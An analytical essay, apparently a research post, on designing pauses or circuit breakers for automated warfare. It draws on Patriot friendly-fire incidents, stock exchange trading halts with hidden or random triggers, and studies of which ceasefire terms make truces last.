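A day or two after the Tornado's loss (accounts differ), a Patriot radar south of Najaf locked on to an American F-16 fighter. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that destroyed the radar dish but hurt nobody, according to *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces* (2003). The Defense Science Board found that the Americans had mistaken the battery for an enemy one.

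The published accounts do not mention whether this battery's launchers were on standby. The pilot could not have known, because an aircraft can detect a radar lock but not a launcher's setting. A side that keeps its radars on during a pause may therefore look ready to fire when it is not.

### Did the restart cause the second loss?

On 2 April a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reported that White's last e-mail home had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his main concerns.

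According to Hawley, the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later blamed the false report on electromagnetic interference from radars. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare them, but the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor found no missile at the end of its flight, and its seeker locked on to the F/A-18 nearby.

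The public summary by US Central Command, which ran the war, gives a different account. Two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, and grew more confident because their reports agreed. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The newspaper describes an order to launch rather than to get ready, and does not mention standby.

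The two versions could both be true if Central Command described the order by its effect. Hawley was well placed to know, because he had studied the shootings for the Army and spoken to the officer who led its inquiry. Scharre gives the same account but relies partly on correspondence with Hawley, so he does not confirm it independently. The Defense Science Board's full report might settle the matter, but it is classified. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* reports that commanders barred fully automatic launcher modes after the F/A-18's loss, which fits Hawley's claim that batteries were still using them on 2 April.

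The restart therefore probably contributed, though the evidence comes mainly from one well-informed person. But standby did not create the danger, since a battery in automatic mode with its launchers at ready all along would probably have fired at the same false missile, perhaps sooner. Standby gave the officers time to check again, and the order to get ready ended that time before anyone had found the mistake. The director apparently did not realise, or forgot, that the batteries were in the state described in the bottom row of the table.

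A second look might not have helped much. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, Patriot radars could produce false missile tracks when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft. If that happened here, the batteries' reports agreed because their radars were interfering with each other, so their agreement was not evidence of a real missile.

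A safer design would put the battery in semi-automatic mode whenever its launchers return to ready, and require a separate order for automatic fire. The extra order would take a few seconds. This safeguard would matter more against an enemy who understood the system. Suppose the northern boats in the strait are on standby but still in automatic mode. The southern navy could send a decoy towards them, wait for a worried officer to order the boats to ready, and let them fire at a passing ferry. The north would then appear to have broken the pause.

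### Running, halted or restarting

After the second loss, the US Air Force, which controlled the air defences, barred Patriot batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley thought this took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can ask for approval, but no more missiles came.

Suppose a radar detects a missile two minutes before the last moment an interceptor can stop it. Taking the launchers off standby takes ten seconds, which leaves almost two minutes for checks. If approval takes three minutes, the response comes too late to stop the missile, even with the radar and launchers running. The exploitable window then depends almost entirely on how long it takes to authorise a response.

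The batteries engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths. It seems likely that Patriot saved more lives than it took. The two mistaken shootings killed three people, while in 1991 a single Scud that a Patriot battery failed to stop killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia.

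That failure also shows a technical danger in leaving a defence running. Because of a timing error, the Patriot computer tracked missiles less precisely the longer it ran. According to *Machine Failing*, specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to go so long without restarting the computer. A force that kept its defences on through a long pause would need to restart them in turn, so that some were always working.

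Halting Patriot also had a benefit. Scharre credits the operators' ability to do so with preventing further shootings, because the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss could easily have recurred. In training, batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, better identification friend or foe (IFF) systems, and safe corridors for returning aircraft. Hawley agreed that crews should question the computer, but doubted that people could watch an automated system reliably for long. The general who asked for Hawley's study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." A long pause would give crews many more uneventful hours to watch through.

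### Stopping attacks but not defences

A defence-preserving pause would keep interceptors and self-defence working, in addition to the surveillance that Brown, Gould and Hamilton would leave running. If the northern boats can still stop a landing during a pause, the south gains little from attacking then or from using decoys to trigger one.

A pause meant to give people time to think would leave air and missile defences, the weapons that people have automated most, reacting at full speed. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that countries have had automatic defences of this kind since at least the 1980s, because some threats arrive too fast for people to respond. In automatic mode, several short-range systems fire about six seconds after detecting a target, according to *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of automated air defences.

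Iran's air defences were in a similar position on 8 January 2020. Hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed American troops. Its attack was over, and its air defence crews were on the highest alert for an American reply. One crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner over Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. An Iranian commander said the crew had mistaken it for a cruise missile. The crew had tried to ask for authorisation but could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. The two countries had not agreed a pause, but the danger would be much the same during a pause, especially if airlines assumed the quiet made it safe to fly.

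### Free, tight and hold

Air defence commanders can already limit their crews' fire without stopping it completely, by giving one of three weapons control orders. Under "weapons free", a crew may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. Commanders can also set different orders for different types of target, such as free for ballistic missiles and tight for aircraft.

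A pause could therefore move a force from free to tight instead of switching it off, and a restart could go back one step at a time. Each step gives the enemy a different opening. On hold, the northern boats may fire to defend themselves but not the island, so southern landing craft can sail past safely if they don't fire at the boats. On tight, the boats may sink the landing craft, but only after identifying them, so the south could disguise the craft as fishing boats.

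Orders such as weapons hold cannot correct a mistaken identification. A pause under weapons hold would still permit self-defence, so it would not have prevented the shot that killed the Tornado's crew. Patriot had no general air defence role in the war, only permission to defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command found the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed the rules.

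Similar mistakes have happened since the Patriot incidents of 2003. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members ejected safely (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). The ship nearly hit a second aircraft. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some of them systemic.

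### When one side's defence looks like an attack

The main objection to a defence-preserving pause is that many weapons serve both attack and defence, so each side may see the other's defence as a breach. The F-16's attack on the Patriot radar is a small example. The aircraft and the radar belonged to the same country, but their operators still could not tell defence from attack, and the pilot fired in self-defence at a defensive system.

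Interceptor drones make it harder to distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones. Patriot's missiles are built to hit airborne targets, but a small drone that can ram another drone can often also dive on a truck. Ukraine's Octopus is meant to intercept incoming drones, yet a Russian officer who saw a hundred similar drones take off during a pause could not be sure of their targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the most urgent issue in military AI is its spread into a wider range of uses than earlier, more bounded systems had. As weapons become less specialised, a pause has to depend more on rules about their use and less on lists of permitted equipment.

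Jamming raises the same difficulty. The southern navy might jam the radio band that attacking drones use, and so cut the northern boats' link to the shore. If those boats need permission from the shore to fire, the south's defensive jamming also stops them from firing. Firing at a missile launcher before it launches can be the most effective defence, but it is plainly an attack to the side that owns the launcher.

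One reply is to limit defence by area. Each navy could keep its interceptors on its own side of the strait's middle line, and radar would show any that crossed. In a strait 6 kilometres wide, however, a drone flying at 60 metres a second could cross from the middle to the far shore in 50 seconds, leaving little time to react. Jamming also spreads across the line. Area limits would work better with a wide empty zone between the two forces.

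The rule could instead allow defensive fire only at uncrewed machines. A mistake would then usually destroy equipment without killing anyone, which would give the other side less reason to retaliate. But the crew that shot down the Tornado thought it was firing at a missile, so this rule would not have stopped it. The south could also exploit the rule by putting a few sailors on each landing craft, and the northern boats would have to let them pass.

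The narrowest rule would allow fire only at weapons that are already on their way. This is practical for ballistic missiles, because a computer can predict where they will land. In 2003 Patriot crews did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because of where they were due to fall, according to a Central Command spokesperson cited in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. A drone's path proves less, because a drone can turn at the last moment. Heading straight for a battery does not prove that an aircraft is hostile either, since the Tornado was doing so and was friendly.

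This rule forbids firing at launchers, so the defender has to stop every missile in flight. If northern interceptors stop 90% of them, an average of one missile will get through from a salvo of ten, and five from a salvo of 50, even if the north has enough interceptors to engage all 50. The south could use the pause to bring up more launchers in full view, knowing that the north may not fire at them. The two sides could agree to keep launchers in their depots during a pause. This is easier to check by satellite than whether a drone in the air is there to attack or defend.

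## Hidden and random triggers: evidence from stock exchanges

Leaving defences on during a pause makes an attack less rewarding, but an opponent can still plan around the trigger. In January 2016, investors in China could know that a 5% fall in the index would stop trading. If the trigger is hidden, investors cannot tell when to rush to sell, and an opponent who wants to set it off or stay just below it has to guess. A few stock exchanges hide their triggers, and many more randomise part of a halt.

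### Hidden limits in Frankfurt, published limits in Madrid

The Frankfurt and Madrid exchanges use a mild kind of circuit breaker called a volatility interruption. Each share has a permitted price range. When the next trade would fall outside it, the exchange replaces ordinary trading in that share with an auction, collecting orders for a few minutes and then matching them at a single price. Madrid publishes its ranges, but Frankfurt keeps them secret.

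Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, used 3,271 volatility interruptions on two European exchanges to test whether traders rush to trade before an interruption. In a rush, traders would trade more, and more aggressively, as the price neared its limit, and prices would swing more. Instead, all three gradually declined, and when prices were falling, the price changes even reversed. This held for published and hidden limits, and at different levels of high-frequency trading.

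The sample appears to be the one used in an earlier study, *Managing Excess Volatility* by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, which has the same total of 3,271 interruptions, 2,337 in Frankfurt and 934 in Madrid. They involved the largest companies on each exchange between January 2011 and September 2015, a period that included the euro debt crisis.

Secrecy does not explain why traders did not rush towards Frankfurt's hidden limits, because they did not rush towards Madrid's published ones either. A better test would start with a market where traders do rush towards published limits, as Du and colleagues found in South Korea, and check whether they still did so after the exchange hid the limits.

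Frankfurt's limits were not very secret. Clapham and colleagues estimated them from market data, using the furthest each price had moved from the last auction price in the 15 minutes before an interruption. When they tested this method on Madrid's published limits, more than 81% of the estimates were within 0.25 percentage points of the actual limit. Traders could have made similar estimates, and the researchers suggest this may be why hiding the limits made no significant difference to how much an interruption calmed prices. The two exchanges also differ in other ways, such as how long an interruption lasts, which is at least two minutes in Frankfurt and at least five in Madrid.

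The earlier study, however, found that trades and price swings jumped on average shortly before an interruption on both exchanges. Both findings could be right if trading was much busier than usual but slowed as the price came closest to its limit. The jump could also have been a rush to trade before the interruption, or a reaction to whatever news was moving the price.

If Clapham is right, traders may have stayed calm because an interruption does them so little harm. Frankfurt's limits, mostly about 3% by the researchers' estimate, were tighter than China's 5% trigger. But a trader in Frankfurt who misses the chance to sell can enter an order in the auction and may sell about two minutes later, whereas investors in China feared being unable to sell until the next day. Some traders may also hold back deliberately. *The ex ante effects of trade halting rules on informed trading strategies*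 (Subrahmanyam, 1997) presents a model in which well-informed traders trade less to avoid causing a closure.

American evidence on published triggers is mixed. The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the market-wide halts of March 2020. But *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) found that the rule for pausing single shares on Nasdaq raised volatility and trading volume before a pause. The study compared pauses between June 2010 and June 2014 with similar price moves before the rule existed. These pauses lasted only five minutes, and traders could keep placing orders during them, so making a halt short and mild does not always prevent a rush to trade before it.

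Exchanges that hide their limits have worried more about traders triggering halts deliberately. *Circuit Breakers*, by Clapham, Gomber and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey of 44 trading venues, 38 of which had circuit breakers. Only three withheld details of how their breakers worked, arguing that traders who knew the thresholds might interrupt trading on purpose.

### Letting an official decide

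An exchange can also make halts hard to predict by letting an official decide when to call them. Subrahmanyam compared such halts with automatic ones in *On rules versus discretion in procedures to halt trade* (1995), and restated the case for discretion in *Stock market circuit breakers*, a 2012 review for the British government.

The main argument for discretion is that an official can consider more than the price. If a share falls because buyers have temporarily disappeared, a halt could protect small investors. If it falls because the company is worth less than people thought, a halt only delays the new price. An automatic trigger cannot distinguish between the two. Discretion also adds a random element, which should weaken the magnet effect because traders cannot see exactly where the halt will come.

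Subrahmanyam acknowledged that investors may distrust halts that look arbitrary. American exchanges still use discretion to halt trading in single shares, and Marshall, Rogers and Zechman (2018) note in *Why can't I trade?* that the reasoning behind these halts remains a "mystery". There were at least five such halts on 97% of trading days between 2012 and 2015. The 2016 survey asked venues about their most important price-triggered breakers and found none that depended on discretion.

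In war, a person can notice things that an index would miss, as General Weyand did before Tet. But a flash war could do most of its damage before anyone had read the first report. An exchange official also has little reason to care which trader wins, whereas a northern admiral who could halt both navies would be tempted to do so whenever the north was losing. If each admiral could halt only one navy, neither would have much reason to stop first.

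### When a random trigger starts a rush

A computer can provide the random element without the delay. Whether that prevents a rush depends on how the chance of a halt changes as the fighting goes on.

Suppose that the trigger in the strait lies somewhere between the 11th and 20th shots in a minute, and call each of those ten shots a step. Rushing to act before the halt costs a navy 2 points, in wasted ammunition and a lost chance to calm things down. Being caught by the halt with its task unfinished costs 10. A navy should rush if:

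chance of a halt at the next step × 10 > 2

It therefore rushes once that chance exceeds 20%.

If a computer picks one of the ten steps, each equally likely, the chance of a halt at the first step is 10%. But every step that passes without a halt leaves fewer places where the trigger could be. At step k, if no halt has come yet, the chance is:

1 / (11 − k)

| Step | Chance that the fighting gets this far without a halt | Chance of a halt at this step if it does |
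|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 6 | 50% | 20% |
| 7 | 40% | 25% |
| 9 | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 100% |

At step six the chance of a halt is exactly 20%, so the navy has no reason to prefer rushing. At step seven the chance is 25%, so it rushes. If both navies knew the halt would come at step ten, they would rush just before it in every clash that lasted that long. The random trigger starts the rush three steps sooner, but only in the 40% of those clashes that reach step seven.

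A different rule avoids the rush. At each step, the computer has a 10% chance of halting the boats, regardless of what has happened before. Because the chance never rises above 20%, waiting is always better than rushing. But the halt may come too late to be useful. The chance of getting through ten steps without one is 0.9^10, or about 35%.

Raising the chance to 20% at each step would cut the share of clashes that run through all ten steps to 11% without starting a rush, but only if the loss from being caught is no more than 10. If the loss were 50, because a navy might lose an island, any chance above 4% would start a rush. A breaker with a constant 4% chance would let 66% of clashes run through all ten steps. So the more the navies have at stake, the less reliable a random breaker must be to avoid a rush.

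A constant chance of a halt at each step also leaves no safe level for an attacker who wants to stay just below the trigger. But it halts some clashes that would have ended by themselves. With a 10% chance at each step, a clash that would have ended after three steps has a 27% chance of causing a halt.

### Auctions that close at a random moment

Exchanges already randomise when a halt ends. Of the 17 volatility interruptions in the 2016 survey, 11 ended at a random moment. In Frankfurt and Madrid, the auction can run for up to 30 seconds beyond its minimum length. If an auction closed at a known second, a trader could wait until just before then to place or cancel a large order, leaving others no time to respond. With a random close, a trader who waits risks missing the auction.

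Both exchanges used random endings, so comparing them cannot show how well random endings work. But the reasoning behind random endings applies to the rush to seize territory before a ceasefire, when a late attack is advantageous because the enemy has no time to respond.

In the earlier example, the islet in the strait is worth 10 points to the south, which loses 5 points capturing it. If the north could counter-attack, it would retake the islet 60% of the time. If a counter-attack takes ten minutes and the ceasefire starts at exactly 1 p.m., the south gains a net 5 points by landing at 12:55.

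If the ceasefire can instead start at any moment between noon and 1 p.m., a landing at noon has a one in six chance that the ceasefire will begin before the north can respond. On average, the south then gains and loses nothing. If the ceasefire has still not begun by 12:30, the chance is one in three, and a landing gains 1 point on average. If it has not begun by 12:50, it is certain to begin before the north can respond, and a landing gains the full 5 points. The chance rises as it did in the ten-step example. Keeping the chance constant would avoid this, but the fighting might then go on for hours.

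A random ending could also make it harder to time an attack for the moment a pause ends. If the pause lasts ten minutes plus a random extra time, neither navy can schedule its first volley for the exact second it ends. But software could still open fire the instant the signal to resume arrived, so the boats that received the signal first would have an advantage.

### Triggering on volatility

In *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, Lera, Sornette and Ulmann (2019) propose basing the trigger on volatility, or how much the price is swinging, rather than on a particular price. In their model, a price-based trigger produces a magnet effect, and volatility rises less before a halt when the trigger is based on volatility.

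This result comes from a model, and its designers call it a first step. Frankfurt uses volatility in a more limited way. It adjusts each share's limits according to how much the price has moved in the past, but the trigger is still a price.

The nearest equivalent in the strait would be a trigger that responds to sudden changes in the rate of fire instead of the number of shots. A steady 15 shots a minute would not set it off, but a jump from five to 20 within seconds would. This fits the idea of a flash war better than a simple count does, but it could also let an opponent induce a halt with fewer shots. If the boats stop whenever the rate of fire quadruples, an opponent can wait for a quiet minute with one shot and provoke four in the next. Requiring a minimum number of shots would prevent this, but the opponent could then try to provoke that number.

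### What secrecy costs

An opponent can discover a hidden trigger by probing. The southern navy can provoke the northern boats with decoys and count the shots until they stop. If the trigger is always the 16th shot, the southern navy will learn it from one such incident. Drawing a new trigger at random for every clash prevents this, because the shot count at one halt then doesn't help predict the next.

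Even redrawing the trigger at random each time does not prevent an induced halt, since the south can keep sending decoys until the defence halts. If the trigger lies between the 11th and 20th shots, provoking 20 shots always causes a halt. With a constant 10% chance at each step, the south would need 22 steps to be 90% sure of a halt. It would then need more decoys and be less certain when the halt would come, which matters if the landing craft have to cross at a particular moment.

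Secrecy also makes it hard for two sides to stop together. If each navy secretly picks one of the ten steps for its own boats to stop at, they will pick the same step only 10% of the time. Otherwise, one navy stops while the other fires an average of between three and four more shots. A shared trigger avoids this, but then both navies, or someone they trust, must have access to the secret.

If the south keeps shooting after the north has stopped, it can claim that it has not reached its own trigger yet, and the north cannot check. Financial regulators have a partial answer. EU exchanges must publish the principles behind their circuit breakers' main settings but report the settings themselves to national regulators, according to the *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. ESMA also dropped a plan to make exchanges regularly publish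 information on when their breakers trip, after some respondents warned that too much detail could help manipulators. Exchanges would instead give qualitative information to the national regulators.

A neutral body could play a similar role in the strait by keeping a record of each navy's secret trigger and checking after a clash whether both navies had obeyed theirs. Unlike a regulator, which can punish an exchange for breaking the rules, it could probably do little more than announce, after the ships had sunk, which navy had cheated.

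Both sides may also misread a surprise halt. If the northern boats suddenly stop, the southern commander may think their software has failed and see an opportunity, or suspect a trick and fire first. The north's own officers may assume a fault and restart the boats. Exchanges avoid most of this confusion by announcing halts, and 35 of the 38 venues with breakers in the 2016 survey confirmed that they tell traders when one trips. A navy could similarly broadcast an authenticated message, but this would also alert its opponent to the chance to exploit the halt.

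### Publishing the odds but not the moment

A compromise would be to publish everything except the outcome of the draw. Both navies would know what the breaker measures, how long the pause lasts and the chance of a halt at each step, but not when the halt will come. Traders in European auctions with random endings similarly know that the extra time can last up to 30 seconds but not when it will end. Publishing the odds makes a sudden pause less likely to look like a trick and leaves an opponent little to gain by probing for them.

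The navies would still need a draw that neither could rig. Each could prepare a long list of random digits and leave a sealed copy with a neutral body. At every step the two sides would exchange their next digits by radio, and both would halt if the sum ended in zero. The chance of a halt at each step would be 10%, and neither navy could change it by choosing its own digits as long as the other's were random. Anyone who later checked the sealed lists could see whether either side had sent a false digit.

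The scheme's weak point is that a digit may never arrive. The navy that sends second has already seen the other's digit, so it knows the result and can withhold its own digit if it dislikes that result. Jamming could also keep a digit from arriving. Either navy can use silence to cause a halt if a missing digit counts as one, or to prevent a halt if it doesn't.

The rule could also include a guaranteed halt as a backstop, for example at step 20. This would bring back a rush just before that step. But with a 10% chance of a halt at each earlier step, only 14% of clashes that didn't end on their own would get that far. A backstop at step 10 would stop the fighting sooner, but 39% of such clashes would reach it. No exchange in the 2016 survey reported using a random trigger, so the case for one depends on calculations like these.

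Reducing the losses of a navy caught by a halt would do more to prevent a rush than hiding the trigger. Suppose the northern boats can still defend themselves during a pause, so they lose 4 points instead of 10 when caught. A navy then rushes only if the chance of a halt exceeds 50%. If the trigger is equally likely to be at each of the ten steps, the rush now starts at step ten instead of step seven. If the chance of a halt is instead the same at every step, it could rise to 40% without starting a rush, and fewer than 1% of clashes would then get through ten steps without a halt.

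## Which ceasefire terms make truces last

A good trigger can start a pause, but both sides have to keep it. Researchers have compared many ceasefires between human armies to find out which terms go with a lasting peace. The best-known results are in political scientist Virginia Page Fortna's article *Scraps of Paper?* (2003) and her book *Peace Time* (2004).

In a third study, *Interstate Peacekeeping* (2004), Fortna explained why ceasefires are fragile. They depend on reciprocity, with each side holding fire as long as the other does and hitting back if attacked. This works only if both sides gain more from lasting peace than from a sudden attack. Each side must also trust the other, or be sure of noticing an attack in time to avoid being overrun, and someone has to keep accidents from setting off retaliation. Terms in an agreement can therefore help by making an attack less worthwhile,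 by showing each side what the other is doing, or by keeping accidents from escalating.

### Forty-eight ceasefires between states

Fortna collected the 48 ceasefires from interstate wars that ended between 1946 and 1997, counting each pair of enemies separately. She considered a peace to last until the same two states fought another full-scale war, so the 1949 ceasefire between Israel and Egypt lasted until October 1956. Smaller clashes, such as the 1987 fighting between Ethiopia and Somalia that killed about 300 people, did not end a peace. By the start of 1998, 21 of the 48 ceasefires had failed.

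Unarmed monitors reduced the risk of another war by 85% compared with leaving the two sides to themselves, and armed peacekeepers reduced it by 90%. Risk here means the chance of war breaking out in a given period if peace has lasted until then. If two states had a 10% chance of going back to war each year, they would have a 35% chance of staying at peace for ten years. Cutting the yearly risk by 85%, to 1.5%, would raise that chance to 86%.

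The number of peacekeepers had no significant effect. Fortna did not expect them to stop an army by force, because they are few and lightly armed. Instead, they investigate who fired first, arrange local truces between commanders, and give a government somewhere to complain, so that it has an option besides ignoring an attack or retaliating.

*Guidelines for Designing a Ceasefire in the Russia-Ukraine War* (Charap, Haberman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, gives Fortna's results for other terms. Peace almost always lasted where a demilitarised zone, which both sides keep free of troops, separated the armies by at least 2 kilometres. One example is the ceasefire after the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. Peace broke down in every case where the zone was only partial. After the second ceasefire between India and Pakistan, in 1965, the troops were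 less than 30 yards apart in some places, and fighting resumed.

Peace also tended to last longer when representatives of both sides met in joint commissions to settle disputes. War was more likely to resume when an outsider continued to mediate, possibly because mediators stay longest in the worst disputes. More detailed agreements lasted longer, although Fortna measured detail roughly, by the length of the text.

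*Scraps of Paper?* lists an explicit guarantee from an outside power among the terms that affect how long peace lasts, but few ceasefires between states have had one. One exception was in 1975, when the United States promised Israel that it would take "remedial action" if Egypt broke their ceasefire.

Other terms did less to make peace last. Withdrawal to the pre-war line was associated with unstable peace. Peace lasted in every case where one side gave up land it had held before the war, but enemies seldom agree to that until they have settled the underlying dispute. Limits on arms should make an attack harder, but Fortna's article does not list them among the measures that mattered. Only about a quarter of the agreements had confidence-building measures, such as sharing information about military activities, so Fortna could not tell whether these measures helped.

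### Hard cases and easy ones

The raw figures make peacekeepers look harmful. Another war eventually broke out in more than half of the cases with peacekeepers, but in only a fifth of those without. Fortna compared this with policing: a city sends more officers to districts with more crime, and nobody concludes that the officers cause it. An invented example shows how the figures can mislead:

| | With monitors | Without monitors |
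|---|---|---|
| Hard truces | 40 of 80 fail | 16 of 20 fail |
| Easy truces | 1 of 20 fails | 8 of 80 fail |
| All truces | 41 of 100 fail | 24 of 100 fail |

Monitors lower the failure rate from 80% to 50% for hard truces and from 10% to 5% for easy ones. They look harmful in the bottom row only because most of them went to hard truces.

The opposite bias is also possible. If only states that already want peace accept strong terms, those terms will appear to work even if they do nothing. Fortna therefore looked first at where peacekeepers went. They were much more likely to arrive after a war that ended in a draw, when peace is more fragile than after a clear victory. New missions were also more likely between evenly matched enemies, though less likely after wars that had threatened a state's survival. On the whole, peacekeepers went to the harder cases. When Fortna allowed for these differences,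 the estimate changed from apparent harm to the 85% reduction in risk. *Peace Time* likewise concludes that states usually do more to keep the peace when it is hardest to keep.

This method can correct only for differences that researchers can measure. Sincere intentions are hard to measure, so some of their effect may be attributed to monitors. A better test would use a factor that affects where peacekeepers go but has no other influence on peace, but Fortna could not find one. The cases also overlap, with 19 of the 48 coming from the Arab-Israeli wars. Truces with buffer zones often have monitors too, so it is hard to tell which of the two kept the peace.

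### Outside pressure and the military balance

In *Making and Keeping Peace*, Werner and Yuen (2005) studied the same 48 ceasefires and were less hopeful about agreements. They accepted that strong terms can help two sides cooperate, but argued that a side that expects to gain better terms from another war has a reason to start one, whatever it has signed. They found that ceasefires were more likely to fail when outsiders had pressed the two sides to stop. Such pressure can end a war before the fighting has shown who would win, and it usually fades.

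Suppose outsiders impose a truce in the strait that gives each navy half of the 100 points at stake. The southern navy believes that it could win 70 points by fighting on but would lose 10 in the process, so war is worth 60 points to it and the truce only 50. While the outsiders threaten a 20-point penalty for attacking, war is worth only 40 points and the south keeps the truce. Once the threat fades, it attacks. A buffer zone and monitors that raised the south's losses from attacking by 5 points would not prevent the attack, because war would still be worth 55. If they raised those losses by 15 points, war would be worth 45 and the truce would hold.

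The two findings can both be right. Terms matter when the gain from breaking a truce is small, but a large shift in power, like Croatia's during its long ceasefire, can outweigh them.

*Ensuring Peace* (Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter, 2008) extended Fortna's data to cover 1914 to 2001, which gave 188 ceasefires. The overall strength of an agreement had almost no effect on how long peace lasted, but peace lasted longer when the winner had replaced the loser's government. Charap and colleagues point out that the same study also found longer peace where agreements provided for on-site checks and aerial surveillance. A single score for an agreement's strength can hide the effect of a few useful terms if it combines them with many useless ones.

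The effect of outside pressure also depends on its kind. In *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, Pechenkina (2020) studied ceasefires from the same period and found that diplomatic pressure was associated with breakdown, economic pressure had no long-run effect, and military pressure was associated with longer peace. These results held when Pechenkina compared similar ceasefires with and without pressure. They fit the example of the strait, in which a penalty works only if it is large enough to cancel the gain from fighting and lasts as long as the temptation to fight.

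These studies support separating forces and monitoring them more than they support strong agreements in general. Michaela Mattes, whose work Charap and colleagues also review, studied 125 territorial disputes between states and found that demilitarised zones and mutual inspections of forces helped.

### Ceasefires in civil wars

Wars between states have become rare, so most recent research concerns civil wars. *Introducing the ETH/PRIO Civil Conflict Ceasefire Dataset* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) lists 2,202 ceasefires in 109 civil conflicts between 1989 and 2020, including verbal deals and ceasefires that only one side declared. In nearly 70% of cases, the parties gave a peaceful settlement as a main reason for stopping the fighting.

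The blog post *Ceasing Fire* (2025) quotes figures that the New York Times published from this dataset. The ceasefires were not formally written down in 68% of cases, so a study of written agreements misses about two-thirds of them. Ceasefires that failed typically lasted between 65 and 193 days. Violence was most likely to resume quickly after ceasefires declared for humanitarian reasons.

That last figure is weaker evidence of failure than it seems. Many humanitarian ceasefires are meant to last only until aid has arrived or the wounded have left, so fighting may resume because the agreed time is up. A military circuit breaker is more like these ceasefires than an armistice. If the navies hold fire for ten minutes and then resume fighting, the breaker has worked as designed, although it may have achieved nothing.

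The timing of civil-war ceasefires makes them hard to compare. *Costs and Cover* (Clayton, Nygård and colleagues, 2022) argues that warring parties are more willing to accept a ceasefire when violence is intense. If so, many ceasefires begin in the worst conditions, which may partly explain why they fail. A circuit breaker would have the same problem, because it trips only when a clash is growing fast.

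Monitors and enforcement also work fairly well in civil wars. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna 2004) found that peacekeepers reduced the risk of another civil war by more than 55%, a smaller effect than they had between states. *Does flexibility promote the implementation of civil war ceasefire agreements* tested 50 observations and found that agreements with enforcement provisions were less likely to break down in violations, while joint committees made no significant difference. With so few observations, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the committees, but the result weakens the case for relying on a joint committee alone.

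*From Iran to Ukraine, lasting ceasefires remain elusive* (Wise, 2026) drew on research into the University of Edinburgh's collection of written ceasefires. Violence stopped for longer when the parties made long-term commitments to reduce their ability to fight, such as disbanding forces, creating demilitarised zones and accepting outside monitors. Public statements suggested that the truces of spring 2026 in Iran and Ukraine had no strong provisions for such commitments. When President Trump announced the truce with Iran in April, he did not explain who would check it or which actions would break it.

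The truce in Ukraine ran from 9 to 11 May, and Ukraine accused Russia of violating it throughout. The truce with Iran was meant to last two weeks but was still in place when Wise wrote six weeks later. Wise thought it had survived mainly because Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states refused to help the United States escort tankers, an operation Iran had threatened to answer with attacks. A truce with weak terms can therefore outlast its deadline if other governments make it harder to resume the war.

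Wise also described a dispute about who was bound by a truce. After Israel and Lebanon extended their ceasefire in May, Israel bombed Hezbollah sites and argued that this did not violate the ceasefire because Hezbollah had not signed it. A pause that covered only autonomous weapons would invite a similar argument that attacks with crewed weapons were allowed.

### Drones and sensors as monitors

A ceasefire in Ukraine would be hard to monitor with people alone. Charap and colleagues estimate that the line of conflict is about 3,300 kilometres long, so matching the ratio of past missions, around 100 peacekeepers per kilometre, would take 330,000 people. They recommend doing much of the monitoring with long-range drones over open country, cameras and microphones in towns, tethered balloons with radar, and buoys and uncrewed boats on the water. Russia and Ukraine already have such equipment,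 so they would learn little from the sensors that they could not find out for themselves. The sensors are meant to give the monitors information that does not depend on either side.

The previous ceasefire in Ukraine shows why monitoring may not be enough. The Minsk agreements, which were meant to end the fighting that began in 2014, had international observers, who used some remote sensors. But the observers had no authority to say who was responsible for a violation, and the agreements set no penalties, so they could record an attack in detail without any consequences for the attacker. Key passages were also vague, and the security zone had no defined coordinates.

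Sensors may also encourage some violations. Researchers cited by Charap and colleagues suggest that a side may break a truce because the monitors will notice, either to send a message or to see how others react. Late or inaccurate reports can also damage trust. Charap and colleagues propose that the agreement treat interference with a sensor as a violation in itself, which would at least give each side more reason not to jam sensors.

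Nobody has yet shown that drones or ground sensors make truces last longer. The nearest evidence is Lo and colleagues' finding on aerial surveillance, which covers a period that ended in 2001. The argument for newer sensors rests on the broader finding that monitoring helps and the assumption that machines can do some of the monitoring.

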